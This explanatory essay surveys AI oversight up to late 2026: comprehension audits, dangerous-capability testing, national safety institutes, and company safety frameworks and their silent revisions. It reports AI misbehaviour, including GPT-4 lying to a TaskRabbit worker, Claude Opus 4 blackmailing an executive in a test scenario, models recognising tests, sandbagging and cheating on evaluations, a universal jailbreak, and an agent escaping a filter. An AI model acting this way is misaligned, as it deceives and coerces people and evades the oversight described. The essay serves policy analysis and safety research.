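In his 2015 post, Altman asked that a person have to act before each new iteration of self-improving software. In 2024, scientists at the International Dialogues on AI Safety agreed that no AI system should copy or improve itself "without explicit human approval and assistance". Both demands suit a machine that rewrites itself in occasional, distinct steps. But companies improve their models through constant experiments and code changes, and AI now does much of that work.

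Anthropic says that its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026 and "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) explain in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* that leading means completing most of a task from a high-level request while a person supervises, corrects and approves the results. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings, so the exact figure deserves some caution.

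OpenAI said in September that people still set its research priorities. By its own measurements, its agents had needed a person to intervene in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks they completed successfully.

Both companies can therefore say that people remain in charge. But because approval is part of the definition of "leads", Claude's share could rise to 100% without anyone breaking the 2024 rule. The figure does not show whether the people approving the work understand it.

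Understanding every change before approving it would take many people. Suppose a laboratory merges 1,000 changes a day and a person needs half an hour to understand each one. Reviewing them would take 500 hours a day, which is full-time work for 63 people. If AI triples the number of changes, the laboratory must find another 125 reviewers or let people approve work they have not understood.

Some staff say this is already happening. Bodkin and colleagues quote an Anthropic employee who sometimes realises "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore", and an OpenAI researcher, Daniel Selsam, who wrote that he barely looks at raw code. These remarks don't show how common the problem is. Bodkin and colleagues also cite a randomised experiment in which programmers who learned a new software library with AI help understood it less well than those without it, and weren't significantly faster on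 average.

### Comprehension audits

In October 2026, Bodkin and colleagues proposed to test staff understanding directly. The audits would cover "contributions", such as a finished experiment or a change to how the company trains its models, however many code changes each involved. An audit would work like this:

1. Auditors with expert knowledge learn how the company's systems work and follow its research as it happens.

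2. They pick a contribution, either at random or because something suggests that nobody looked at it closely. They study the code, records and results without telling the people responsible.

3. They call those people to a meeting at short notice, for perhaps ninety minutes. The team can use AI to find and display its work, but not to answer questions.

4. The auditors ask what the contribution does, why the team designed it that way and how it can fail. Team members must admit if they learned an answer only after finishing the work.

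5. The auditors give a pass, a conditional pass or a failure, and the team can appeal to a review board.

Suppose an AI agent has rewritten the filter that removes dangerous material from the training data, and an auditor asks what happens to a page that the filter cannot classify. It is enough for one engineer to explain what the filter does and why, even if her colleagues can't. The team will probably fail if nobody can say more than that the agent handled it and the scores improved.

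After a failure, the company would have to pause the release of every system that depends on the work, including internal releases, until the team fixed the gap. A department that failed repeatedly would lose its authority to release anything and would have to withdraw affected releases. Individuals would face no penalty, so they would have less reason to bluff.

This specifies what the person should know before agreeing to the next iteration, which Altman left out. It also resembles Wiener's suggestion that human understanding should keep pace with machines, except that Bodkin and colleagues would enforce it by making the machines wait.

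Auditors could examine only a sample, which can miss rare failures just as test runs can. The first three rows below come from Bodkin and colleagues, who assume random selection and independent failures. The last row extends their calculation to a rarer failure.

| Share of work that would fail | Audits for a 90% chance of finding a failure | Audits for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 9 | 17 |
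| 10% | 22 | 44 |
| 5% | 45 | 90 |
| 1% | 230 | 459 |

At two audits a week, 459 audits would take more than four years. Random audits are therefore a poor way to find the one neglected change that matters, and auditors trying to find it would have to guess where to look. Random audits are still a good way to notice that a company is generally losing track of its work.

Bodkin and colleagues looked for signs of declining attention in more than 2,000 public AI software projects. Between early 2024 and mid-2026, the typical regular contributor's output of code rose by 183%. Reviewers' comments per thousand lines fell to 36% of their earlier level on changes with detectable AI use, and to 46% on other changes. If reviewers wrote the same number of comments on 2.83 times as much code, the rate would fall to about 35%, so they may be working as hard as before but not keeping up with the extra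 code. Public projects may also be a poor guide to what happens inside Anthropic or OpenAI.

The notice is short so that a team has little time to cram before the meeting. A more serious problem is that auditors may depend on the company for money or access and hesitate to fail it. Bodkin and colleagues would prefer mandatory audits by outsiders whom the company does not choose. They also acknowledge that competition could lead companies to weaken the standard over time.

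The audits would deliberately exempt teams from explaining why a trained model behaves as it does, because nobody in the industry can and every team would fail. This exception leaves a large gap, since a company could pass every audit and still train a model that breaks out of its test environment. A team might also explain a program clearly and sincerely but miss a flaw that an AI had hidden in it.

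Nobody has tried a comprehension audit yet. Bodkin and colleagues propose a pilot of 22 audits over three months, which they estimate would take about 1,000 hours of auditors' time and 150 hours of staff time, excluding onboarding and arranging access. Failures in the pilot would not oblige the company to stop anything. If the auditors found few gaps, that could mean the staff understood their work or that the audits were bad at detecting ignorance. The auditors would need the same access as embedded evaluators. OpenAI and Anthropic have both promised to admit such evaluators, but neither company has promised to let them test what its staff understand.

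## Testing for dangerous capabilities

In a capability evaluation, engineers give a model a task and see whether it succeeds. They can do this even if they cannot explain why the model behaves as it does. The most important evaluations test for abilities that could do serious harm, such as breaking into computer networks or helping someone make a biological weapon.

### From a threat to a judgement

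Suppose evaluators are worried that a criminal will use an AI model to attack a company. They would go through five steps:

1. They describe the threat, including who the criminal is, what the model does for him and how much damage could follow.

2. They choose a task to stand for it. Attacking a real company would be illegal, so they build an imitation network with typical weaknesses.

3. They try to draw out the model's best performance, which evaluators call elicitation. They give it hacking tools, plenty of running time and repeated attempts.

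4. They score the attempts, for example by recording how far into the network the model got.

5. Someone decides what the score means for the original threat, and whether the model needs stronger safeguards.

The imitation network may be easier to attack than a real one, for instance because no security staff are watching it. Biology tests resemble the real threat less closely, because evaluators cannot responsibly ask a model to help make a pathogen and see if it works. They ask it laboratory questions instead. In April 2026 the testing group SecureBio found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could help troubleshoot virology experiments "above expert level", according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). This is worrying, but a novice with excellent advice may still lack the equipment or manual skill to follow it.

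Poor elicitation makes a model look safer than it is. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes what the company has given some outside testers to avoid this, including early versions of models, versions with fewer safeguards and access to the model's written reasoning. The reasoning can reveal "sandbagging", in which a model deliberately does badly because it has noticed the test. OpenAI also asked biologists to try their own scenarios on a model that refuses nothing and estimate how much it would help someone less experienced. These estimates are cheaper to obtain than results from a trial with real novices, but they are weaker evidence.

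Scoring can go wrong even on simple tasks. In *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House*, an Associated Press story in La Nación from November 2026, the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor gives the example of an AI agent booking a flight. Older methods check only whether the agent booked the right flight, so they miss any serious mistake it made along the way. Kapoor wants evaluators to examine every step. There is still no standard process for testing how safely agents act.

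### What a hundred failures prove

A success is fairly easy to interpret because it shows that the model can break into the imitation network. Failures are harder to interpret because they only put an upper limit on the true success rate. As with clean runs in an escape test, that limit is about three divided by the number of runs at 95% confidence, so 100 independent trials that all fail rule out a success rate above about 3%.

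A model that succeeds only 3% of the time can still be dangerous, because an attacker who makes 50 attempts has a 78% chance of at least one success. Software can easily make that many attempts if nobody notices the failures.

The calculation also assumes the trials are independent. If the evaluators gave the model a broken tool, all 100 trials may have failed for the same reason, and together they provide little more evidence than one trial. Even a sound result applies only to that task and that level of effort by the evaluators. Someone who spends another month improving the model's tools and instructions may get a much higher success rate from the same weights.

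### From demonstrations to government laboratories

The capability demonstrations that Altman suggested in 2015 would have let companies choose what to show. In *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (2021), Jess Whittlestone, a policy researcher at Cambridge, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, argued that AI was moving too fast for traditional policymaking. They wanted governments to build their own capacity to measure what AI systems can do and what effects they have. Governments with their own staff and tests could decide which capabilities and effects to measure.

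ARC Evals (later METR), the evaluation team of the non-profit Alignment Research Center, ran the best-known early test of a frontier model. OpenAI gave the team early versions of GPT-4 before releasing it in March 2023. The team wanted to know whether the model could keep itself running without human help by acquiring money and copying itself to new computers. They connected it to a program that let it run code, reason in writing and delegate work to copies of itself. They then tested it on some of the tasks this would involve, such as writing a phishing message aimed at a particular person, setting up a language model on a new server and hiring people online.

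GPT-4 was ineffective at replicating itself, but one episode from the tests became famous. The model contacted a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people for small jobs, to get help with a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out software. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, it claimed to have a vision impairment, and the worker helped. A researcher was operating the website for the model, so the episode is better evidence that GPT-4 could deceive someone than that it could run such a scheme alone.

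The negative result was preliminary. ARC Evals could not train the model further on the tasks and did not test the final version. OpenAI acknowledged that the final version had improvements, such as the ability to process more text at once, that were relevant to some of the earlier versions' weaknesses.

In May 2023 Toby Shevlane and 20 co-authors turned this kind of testing into a general plan in *Model evaluation for extreme risks*. They distinguished tests of what a model can do from tests of what it is inclined to do, and listed nine dangerous capabilities, including cyber-attacks, manipulation and acquiring weapons. Developers would use the results to decide whether to continue training, whether to release a model and how carefully to guard it. The paper proposed treating a model as highly dangerous if it could cause extreme harm, assuming that someone misused it or that it had harmful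 aims of its own. Under this rule, a model that doesn't show the capability for such harm in testing is acceptable, and evaluators don't have to judge what it is inclined to do.

Several people worked on more than one of these steps. Shevlane's co-authors included Whittlestone, Clark and Paul Christiano, the founder of the Alignment Research Center. Christiano later became head of AI safety at the US government's institute, and another co-author, Jade Leung, became chief technology officer of the British one. These connections are strong evidence that the people who planned government testing also helped to carry it out, though none of the connections involves Altman's post.

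Britain announced its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 as the successor to its Frontier AI Taskforce, and the United States announced its own institute the same month. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* presented testing as a first step that would inform later regulation. A week before the Seoul summit of 2024, the Ada Lovelace Institute, a London research body, argued in *Safety first?* that the British approach was failing to give proper assurance that AI systems were safe. It wanted tests of systems in the settings where people use them, and legal powers in place of voluntary access.

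### A network attack in 32 steps

By 2026 the British institute, now called the AI Security Institute (AISI), was testing models on a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, which AISI estimates would take an expert 20 hours. Transformer reported in April that GPT-5.5 could complete the attack, and that the model seemed about as capable of cyber-attacks as Anthropic's unreleased Mythos, or slightly less.

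Long tasks like this can go from nearly impossible to routine quite suddenly. If a model has to get all 32 steps right and succeeds at each with probability q, it completes the attack with probability q³². At q = 90% this is about 3%, and at q = 98% it is about 52%. Real attackers can retry a step, so the true probabilities would be higher. Evaluators who record only completed attacks could therefore see almost no sign of danger in one model and a serious danger in its successor, so they have good reason to count completed steps as well.

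AISI also tested whether OpenAI's safeguards would stop ordinary users from getting this kind of help. After six hours, its experts found a universal jailbreak, a method that gets round the safeguards on any harmful request. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem and confirmed the fix in its own testing. AISI could not verify the final configuration before GPT-5.5 went on sale.

The episode shows the value of outside testers, who found a flaw that the company had missed. But the public still has only the company's word that the repair worked. Shakeel Hashim, who wrote the Transformer article, said that GPT-5.5 might be perfectly safe, but he objected that OpenAI alone decided whether it was, and had no obligation to act on what AISI found.

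### Eleven hours or 270

METR rates models by the length of task they can complete. It times skilled people on a range of tasks, records how often a model succeeds at each, and fits a curve of roughly this form:

P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

Here P is the model's chance of success, t is the time the task takes a person, and b sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. The model's "time horizon", h, is the task length at which it succeeds half the time.

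In June 2026 METR published an estimate of the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It was about 11 hours (a day and a half of work) if METR counted runs in which the model cheated as failures, and more than 270 hours (nearly seven weeks of work) if it counted them as successes.

The range is so wide partly because the estimated horizon is very sensitive to small changes in the success rate when that rate is already high. If b = 1 and the longest tasks in a test take ten hours, a model that succeeds at half of them has a horizon of ten hours, one that succeeds at 90% has a horizon of 90 hours, and one that succeeds at 95% has a horizon of 190 hours. The last five percentage points, which might be a handful of runs, more than double the estimate.

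Neither way of counting is clearly right. A model that finds the answer in the scoring program has not shown that it can do the work, but it might have been able to do it without cheating. In a hacking test, finding a route that the designers overlooked is arguably part of the skill. METR did not regard the figures as robust, and someone deciding whether to release GPT-5.6 Sol would have learned mainly that the model cheated often enough to make the measurement unreliable.

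AISI has also studied cheating, which it defines as a model pursuing something outside the task or breaking rules it has been given. Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) reports that AISI suggested cheating could become more damaging and harder to detect as models improve. If so, estimates like METR's will become less certain as they become more important.

### Two institutes with few powers

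The American institute has changed its name twice, and since the autumn of 2026 it has been called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It is much smaller than its British counterpart, even though most of the leading developers are American.

| | AISI (United Kingdom) | CAISSI (United States) |
|---|---|---|
| **Annual budget** | About £66 million | $10 million or $15 million |
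| **Access to unreleased models** | By voluntary agreement | By voluntary agreement |
| **Legal duties on developers** | None to share models | No federal duty to report dangerous capabilities |
| **Published results** | Continue | Had stopped by August 2026 |
| **Leadership** | Within a government department | No permanent head, and staff asked to report informally to the White House |

The British figure comes from Mint's *AI oversight*. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports that the government announced another £120 million in October. Mint and the Associated Press put the American figure at $10 million, while Lizzi Lee and Simon Hedlin, writing in the Slovenian newspaper Delo, put it at $15 million. Britain spends several times as much as either figure.

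AISI has achieved a good deal with its funding. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities before release and attracting skilled staff on lower salaries than companies pay. Several other national institutes use AISI's testing software, Inspect.

But AISI cannot require anyone to hand over a model. In September 2026 Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until American agencies had reviewed them. AISI said that month that no organisation outside the United States had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1. Access returned after 17 days. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* reported that AISI was again testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Kanishka Narayan, the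 minister responsible, said that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

So a request from Washington briefly mattered more than the larger British budget. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* has since reported an October plan to transfer three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, which an official said would improve coordination. Critics quoted in La Nación feared that politicians might alter or suppress the centre's findings, while others hoped the move would bring it more money. The centre no longer publishes its reports, so outsiders would find it hard to tell which of these had happened.

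That November, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee praised AISI's work in *Guardrails for growth* (2026), but pointed out that AISI is not a regulator and that voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee early access, or any action when AISI and a company disagree about safety. The government had already tabled a clause that would give it broad discretion to inspect AI companies and test their systems, as Smith described in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (2026).

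Private evaluators depend on developers even more directly. OpenAI's testers sign confidentiality agreements, and the company reviews and approves what they publish. It offers to pay them regardless of their results, and some decline. The approval is meant to protect secrets and catch factual errors, and OpenAI has approved several critical reports. Still, testers need the company's written permission to disclose embarrassing findings about an unreleased model.

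### Models that recognise tests

Evaluators could follow Shevlane's rule and ignore what models were inclined to do as long as the models failed the tests. A model can now complete a 32-step network attack, so evaluators have to face the harder question of whether it would use that ability without being asked.

Models' ability to recognise tests matters most when testing for dangerous capabilities. Shevlane and his co-authors anticipated the problem and included the ability to tell testing from real use in their list of dangerous capabilities. In 2025 Joe Needham and colleagues gave models a mixture of transcripts from tests and from real use. Given one of each, the best model would rate the test as more test-like about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people and 50% for guessing.

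Models also seem to behave differently when they recognise a test. Aengus Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic put models in charge of a fictional company's email, where each model learned that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair. When the researchers had Claude Opus 4 consider whether the scenario was real, it blackmailed the executive in 55% of the runs where it concluded the scenario was real and 6.5% of the runs where it concluded it was being tested. A model's stated beliefs may not drive its behaviour, so this doesn't prove that suspecting a test made the model blackmail less often. But an evaluator who saw only the runs where it suspected a test would have badly underestimated how often it blackmails in the others.

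How much a test is weakened by models recognising it depends on how reliably they do so. Suppose a model has a harmful aim, recognises 99% of tests, and acts on the aim only in tests it doesn't recognise, and then only half the time. It will misbehave in 0.5% of test runs. Suppose also that evaluators initially put the chance that a model is like this at 10%, and that a harmless model never misbehaves.

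| Clean runs | Suspicion, if the model recognises 99% of tests | Suspicion, if it recognises every test |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 100 | 6.3% | 10% |
| 1,000 | 0.07% | 10% |

Running many tests works well if the model sometimes fails to recognise a test, but no number of tests helps if it always recognises them. The middle column assumes that the runs are independent, so the tests must differ from one another. If a model can recognise a test by an implausible company name, it will also recognise a thousand tests that use the same name.

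### What behaviour can support

The right-hand column is essentially the argument of Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*. It runs as follows:

1. Rules on AI increasingly call for evidence that a model has no hidden objectives, will resist loss of control and has limited capacity for catastrophe.

2. Behavioural tests record only what a model does while someone is testing it.

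3. A model that hides a harmful property during tests can produce the same record as a model without the property.

Conclusion: behavioural tests cannot verify these claims, however well evaluators carry them out.

Seth and Sankarapu accept that such tests are enough to show that a capability is present, or to measure bias and robustness. They call a safety claim "fragile", though not necessarily false, if independent parties cannot reproduce the check or if the evidence doesn't support the inference.

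The third premise is sound, but it applies fully only when concealment is nearly perfect, and current models' concealment is often detectable. The premise is also weaker for capabilities than for motives, because evaluators who suspect sandbagging can train the model on the task. To keep hiding the capability, the model would then have to keep failing while the training rewards success.

The first premise is the most doubtful. Seth and Sankarapu surveyed 21 laws, guidelines and company policies but checked only four against the primary text. They treat California's SB-53 as one of the worst mismatches, yet that law mainly requires developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks, and doesn't require them to certify that a model has no hidden objective. Seth and Sankarapu concede that regulators may have chosen to regulate process because certainty is unattainable. They reply that,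 for the gravest risks, the claims in the laws still go beyond what the process can establish.

Seth and Sankarapu also answer several objections they raise themselves. One is that aviation regulators manage well with tests and a structured argument for safety. They respond that aircraft fail in comparatively well-understood ways, within limits set by physics, and that nobody has such limits for frontier AI. This seems right, particularly since an AI system, unlike an aircraft, might behave differently when it detects that it is being tested.

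Another objection is that developers could make a model with bad aims safe by restricting what it can do. Seth and Sankarapu answer that this addresses a different question from the one in the laws. That is true but does little to weaken the objection, because the public presumably cares more about whether a model does harm than about its motives. The better answer is that restrictions failed repeatedly in 2026.

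Their own proposal is to look inside the model. A developer would make a specific claim, for example that its model reliably refuses to help make biological weapons, and support it with three kinds of evidence besides the usual refusal rates:

- a probe, which is a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activity and predicts whether a request is of the forbidden kind

- an experiment that disables parts of the model to find out which ones its refusals depend on

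- a comparison showing that this mechanism appeared during safety training

An independent verifier would reproduce all three on sealed hardware, compare the results with minimum scores set in advance, and publish the outcome even if the attempt failed.

Some evidence suggests that this kind of access helps. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data succeeded, and the team that could only talk to it failed. The same year, Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues built probes that caught 95–99% of deceptive responses while wrongly flagging 1% of ordinary ones. But if one response in 1,000 were deceptive, more than nine in ten alarms from such a probe would be false. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues judged the performance too weak for a robust defence.

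Seth and Sankarapu think the strongest objection to their plan is that it could replace one kind of fragile evidence with another. A probe can give the right answers for the wrong reasons, and a developer could train a model to satisfy the probe. They hope that three kinds of evidence will be harder to fake than one. The full procedure also cannot yet be run on the largest models, because the sealed hardware can handle probes on models of 7 to 70 billion weights but not the more demanding experiments on models above about 400 billion. They therefore want a voluntary pilot. If it fails, they think governments should ask developers to prove less.

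## Company commitments tied to capability thresholds

An evaluation that shows a model is dangerous protects people only if someone acts on the result. Since 2023, the leading developers have published safety frameworks that set out what they promise to do. These frameworks tie levels of model ability to tests, safeguards and decisions.

### The parts of a safety framework

Suppose a company worries that its next model could help someone with an ordinary science degree make a biological weapon. Its framework needs five parts:

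1. A capability threshold, which describes the ability that worries the company.

2. A test that shows whether a model has this ability or is close to it.

3. Safeguards that the company must have ready by then, such as filters that block dangerous answers and protection against theft of the model's weights.

4. Someone who decides whether the model has crossed the threshold and whether the safeguards are good enough.

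5. A consequence if the safeguards are missing, such as delaying the release or stopping the training.

Safeguards should be ready before a model crosses the threshold, but a company learns what a model can do mainly by testing it after training. Anthropic's first framework therefore required a buffer. The company had to test again whenever "effective compute" (training compute, adjusted for better training methods) grew fourfold, and each test had to show that a model would stay below the threshold even with six times as much. For example, a test passed at one unit of effective compute would apply up to six units, but the company would have to test again at four.

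The arithmetic behind the sixfold buffer is sound, but it relies on a prediction that nobody could make. In its public history of the policy, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that its tests in one area had not been designed to establish the buffer and that its techniques could not give confident predictions. In 2024, the company replaced the buffer with a requirement for informal estimates.

### Altman's checkpoint and Anthropic's

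In 2015 Altman proposed that beyond "a certain checkpoint", companies should develop AI only on computers with no network connection. Modern thresholds share this idea's main advantage, that strict rules impose little burden until a model is capable enough to need them. People who disagree about when dangerous models will arrive can still agree on what to do if they arrive.

Altman wanted governments to make the rules, but under the company commitments each developer writes its own thresholds, runs most of the tests and decides whether it has passed. The newer thresholds are also more specific, because each covers one danger and has its own safeguards.

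Anthropic's first framework required stricter safeguards for any model that could copy itself and keep itself running. In 2024 Anthropic turned this threshold into a "checkpoint", which would prompt only further tests and faster preparation. The company said it no longer thought these abilities, at the level first described, needed the stricter safeguards.

### From one framework to twelve

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy on 19 September 2023. It defined a series of AI Safety Levels, each with its own safeguards. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. A week later ARC Evals, now METR, published a general description of such policies.

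OpenAI followed in December 2023 with its Preparedness Framework, which rated risks as low, medium, high or critical. OpenAI would rate each model with its safeguards in place, and would not release one rated above medium or continue developing one rated above high. In May 2024 Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework, which set "Critical Capability Levels" and early-warning tests meant to detect when a model was approaching them.

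That same month, at the AI summit in Seoul, sixteen companies agreed to publish frameworks before the next summit, in France in February 2025. Each would decide which risks were intolerable and how to measure them. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds they had set. More companies joined later. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) counted twelve developers that had published a framework.

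Anthropic credits its policy with encouraging OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt similar ones. The dates are consistent with this, but Anthropic is not a neutral judge of its own influence. The three frameworks may also have drawn on the plan for testing dangerous capabilities that Shevlane and his co-authors, who included people at all three companies, published in May 2023.

### OpenAI's cyber levels, from "High" to "Critical"

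In April 2025 OpenAI revised its framework and dropped persuasion as a category. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz found this decision unconvincing (*OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*). The revised *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three areas of capability, including cybersecurity. Fortune (2025) reported that the company would now consider releasing even a critical-risk model if a rival had already released a similar one.

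The two cyber levels that matter are these:

| | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| **What the model can do** | Develop working attacks on unknown flaws in well-defended systems, or give meaningful help with complex, stealthy intrusions | Find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a broad goal |
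| **When safeguards must be ready** | Before release | During development as well |
| **First model at this level** | GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026 | Astra, September 2026 |

The second row comes from OpenAI's announcement, quoted in All Global News' *OpenAI May Loosen AI Safeguards Amidst Competition*. The row matters because a model can do harm before anyone outside the company uses it.

OpenAI treated the February model as High as a precaution, having already said that it would plan as though each new model could reach that level. Six months later, on 7 August, after a few days of tests on Astra, the company announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the next level, Critical. It paused some internal work on Astra, tightened security and began monitoring everything the model did as an agent. OpenAI therefore introduced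 these development safeguards after the model may already have crossed the threshold, which is the problem Anthropic's buffer was supposed to prevent.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes detectors that read the model's internal activity at every token (a word or part of a word) and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes. If they cannot establish within another 30 minutes that a serious alarm is false, they should pause the activity. The monitoring is expensive, using about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors. It could also leave an agent running for an hour after the first warning sign, long enough for it to take many actions.

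OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026). Astra had scored 100% on a test of attacks on known flaws, but some of those flaws might have been in its training data. So OpenAI built another test from 20 more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. Astra did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and exploited two previously unknown flaws. In tests led by experts, it broke out of a hardened browser and, separately, gained full control of a hardened operating system.

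These results alone did not settle the matter, because two systems are not "many", and OpenAI chose the stricter reading. It then had to decide whether its safeguards were good enough. In a set of attempts to get round restrictions on cyber-attacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made ten against Astra would still have a 59% chance of getting past it at least once. OpenAI has other filters that might stop the attacker, and it judged that the safeguards together reduced the risk enough for release.

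OpenAI initially restricted Astra's most advanced cyber features to a small group of testers. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that the safeguards might also interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to security. In November the company released GPT-6 Cyber, which it also rated Critical, to vetted customers. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reported that the model had helped develop working attacks on 588 previously unknown flaws in Linux. OpenAI said it had also used the model to find 81 serious flaws in Firefox, which Mozilla had begun to fix. A Critical rating thus limits who can use a model and under what conditions, but doesn't prevent its release.

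The framework clearly had some effect, since the 7 August pause in work followed directly from the threshold, even though it hurt the company. The framework deserves less credit for the two-week halt in reinforcement learning, which OpenAI linked to the attack on Hugging Face, an incident that did not involve Astra.

The weakest part was the judgement that development could safely resume. On 20 September, little more than three weeks after OpenAI restarted its largest training run under stricter requirements, an agent reached an outside chatbot through a badly configured filter. OpenAI then paused training and testing for 11 days, as the Chinese news site IT之家 reported in *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. OpenAI had been wrong about at least one of its training environments, and nobody outside the company could have overruled it.

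By then OpenAI was already rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), which it published on 18 November, the company said models now need a safety review before each new stage, and that it trains frontier models without live internet access. This is close to what Altman wanted beyond his checkpoint, although OpenAI adopted it after an accident.

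### Anthropic drops its pledge

Until February 2026, Anthropic had an unconditional public commitment, set out in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that keep the risk acceptable. Version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February, replaced that commitment with plans for what the company would do by itself and recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) states that the company cannot commit to following those recommendations unilaterally.

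One of several reasons Anthropic (2026) gave in its announcement was that the thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so the company could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but the results didn't prove that the risk was high either. By the time a laboratory trial with human participants had finished, more powerful models were available.

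Another reason was that some of the later safeguards might be impossible for one company to implement alone. Anthropic cited a report by RAND, an American research institute, which found that security against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need government help. Anthropic could have kept the old structure by defining the higher levels to be easy to meet, but it thought this would defeat the purpose.

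The main reason was competition. If a careful developer paused while careless ones continued, the careless ones would set the pace of development, and the careful one could no longer do research on the best models. This worry is reasonable, and much the same as the one Musk raised in 2017.

Anthropic retained two promises to delay. If it has a clear lead in building a highly capable model, it will wait until it can make a strong case that the risk is contained or no longer thinks it has a significant lead. If all its close competitors have strong safeguards, it will wait until its own are at least as good. Neither promise applies to a close race against a careless competitor, which Anthropic described as likely enough to prepare for and which may be the situation where a pause would matter most.

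The rewrite also added a requirement that Anthropic publish a Risk Report every three to six months explaining why it thinks the benefits of its models justify their risks. If the case for going ahead depends heavily on other companies' models being dangerous anyway, the chief executive cannot approve the report without the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company. Anthropic now also sets itself public goals with target dates. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company met one of them, an automated search for ways round its filters, almost three months early.

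Critics thought this was a poor exchange. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode included the rewrite in a long list of complaints, which Zvi Mowshowitz reproduced in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Calvin objected that Anthropic had abandoned its unilateral commitments to slow down or stop when it could not give enough assurance about the risk. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied with his own list, which included the company's decision to delay its Mythos model. Mowshowitz agreed that the decisions on Amodei's list had been costly.

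Karnofsky (2026), who worked at Anthropic, defended the change in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, and that it had warned it might drop important commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. But he admitted that it had been easy to think Anthropic was binding itself. If he is right, Anthropic gave up less in the rewrite than it seemed to, because the original promise was less firm than many readers believed.

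Anthropic has since slowed down anyway. *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* (Mathur) reported that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported that the company had also paused the general release of new advanced models. These steps are good evidence that a company can restrain itself without a binding pledge. However, competitors and governments cannot plan around a voluntary pause, because the company can end it whenever it chooses.

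Conditional promises are also fragile when several developers depend on each other to keep them. Suppose five developers each agree to hold back as long as the other four do, and each has an independent 10% chance of going ahead regardless. The chance that all five hold back is only 59%. If the promises were unconditional, the other four would still be committed to holding back when one went ahead. Anthropic argues that those four would then fall behind the least careful company, which is a strong argument for rules that bind all five.

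### Silent revisions

Readers who want to know how a framework has changed usually start with the developer's own summary. In September 2026, Louis Yiven Zhu of the Oxford Internet Institute measured how much these summaries leave out.

Zhu collected every public version he could retrieve from the twelve developers. Seven of them had published at least two labelled versions. He compared 12 pairs of consecutive versions, which together contained 710 commitments, in three steps:

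1. Find each commitment from the old version in the new one, and look for new commitments.

2. Count a change as material if it affects what the commitment covers, what triggers it, who must act, how firm the duty is, what the developer discloses or what happens as a result.

3. Read only the developer's account of the revision, and ask whether it would tell a reader that this commitment had changed and in which direction.

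If M is the number of material changes, S the number that the account does not mention at all, and P the number that it mentions only partly, the two main measures are:

strict rate = (S + P) / M

lenient rate = S / M

A change counts as partly announced if, for example, the developer writes that its safeguard requirements are now "less prescriptive" without listing which ones.

| Revision | Material changes | Announced | Partly announced | Silent |
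|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 1.0 to 2.0 | 79 | 35 | 32 | 12 |
| Anthropic, 2.2 to 3.0 | 86 | 28 | 31 | 27 |
| OpenAI, first version to 2 | 42 | 18 | 14 | 10 |
| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 | 32 | 8 | 11 | 13 |
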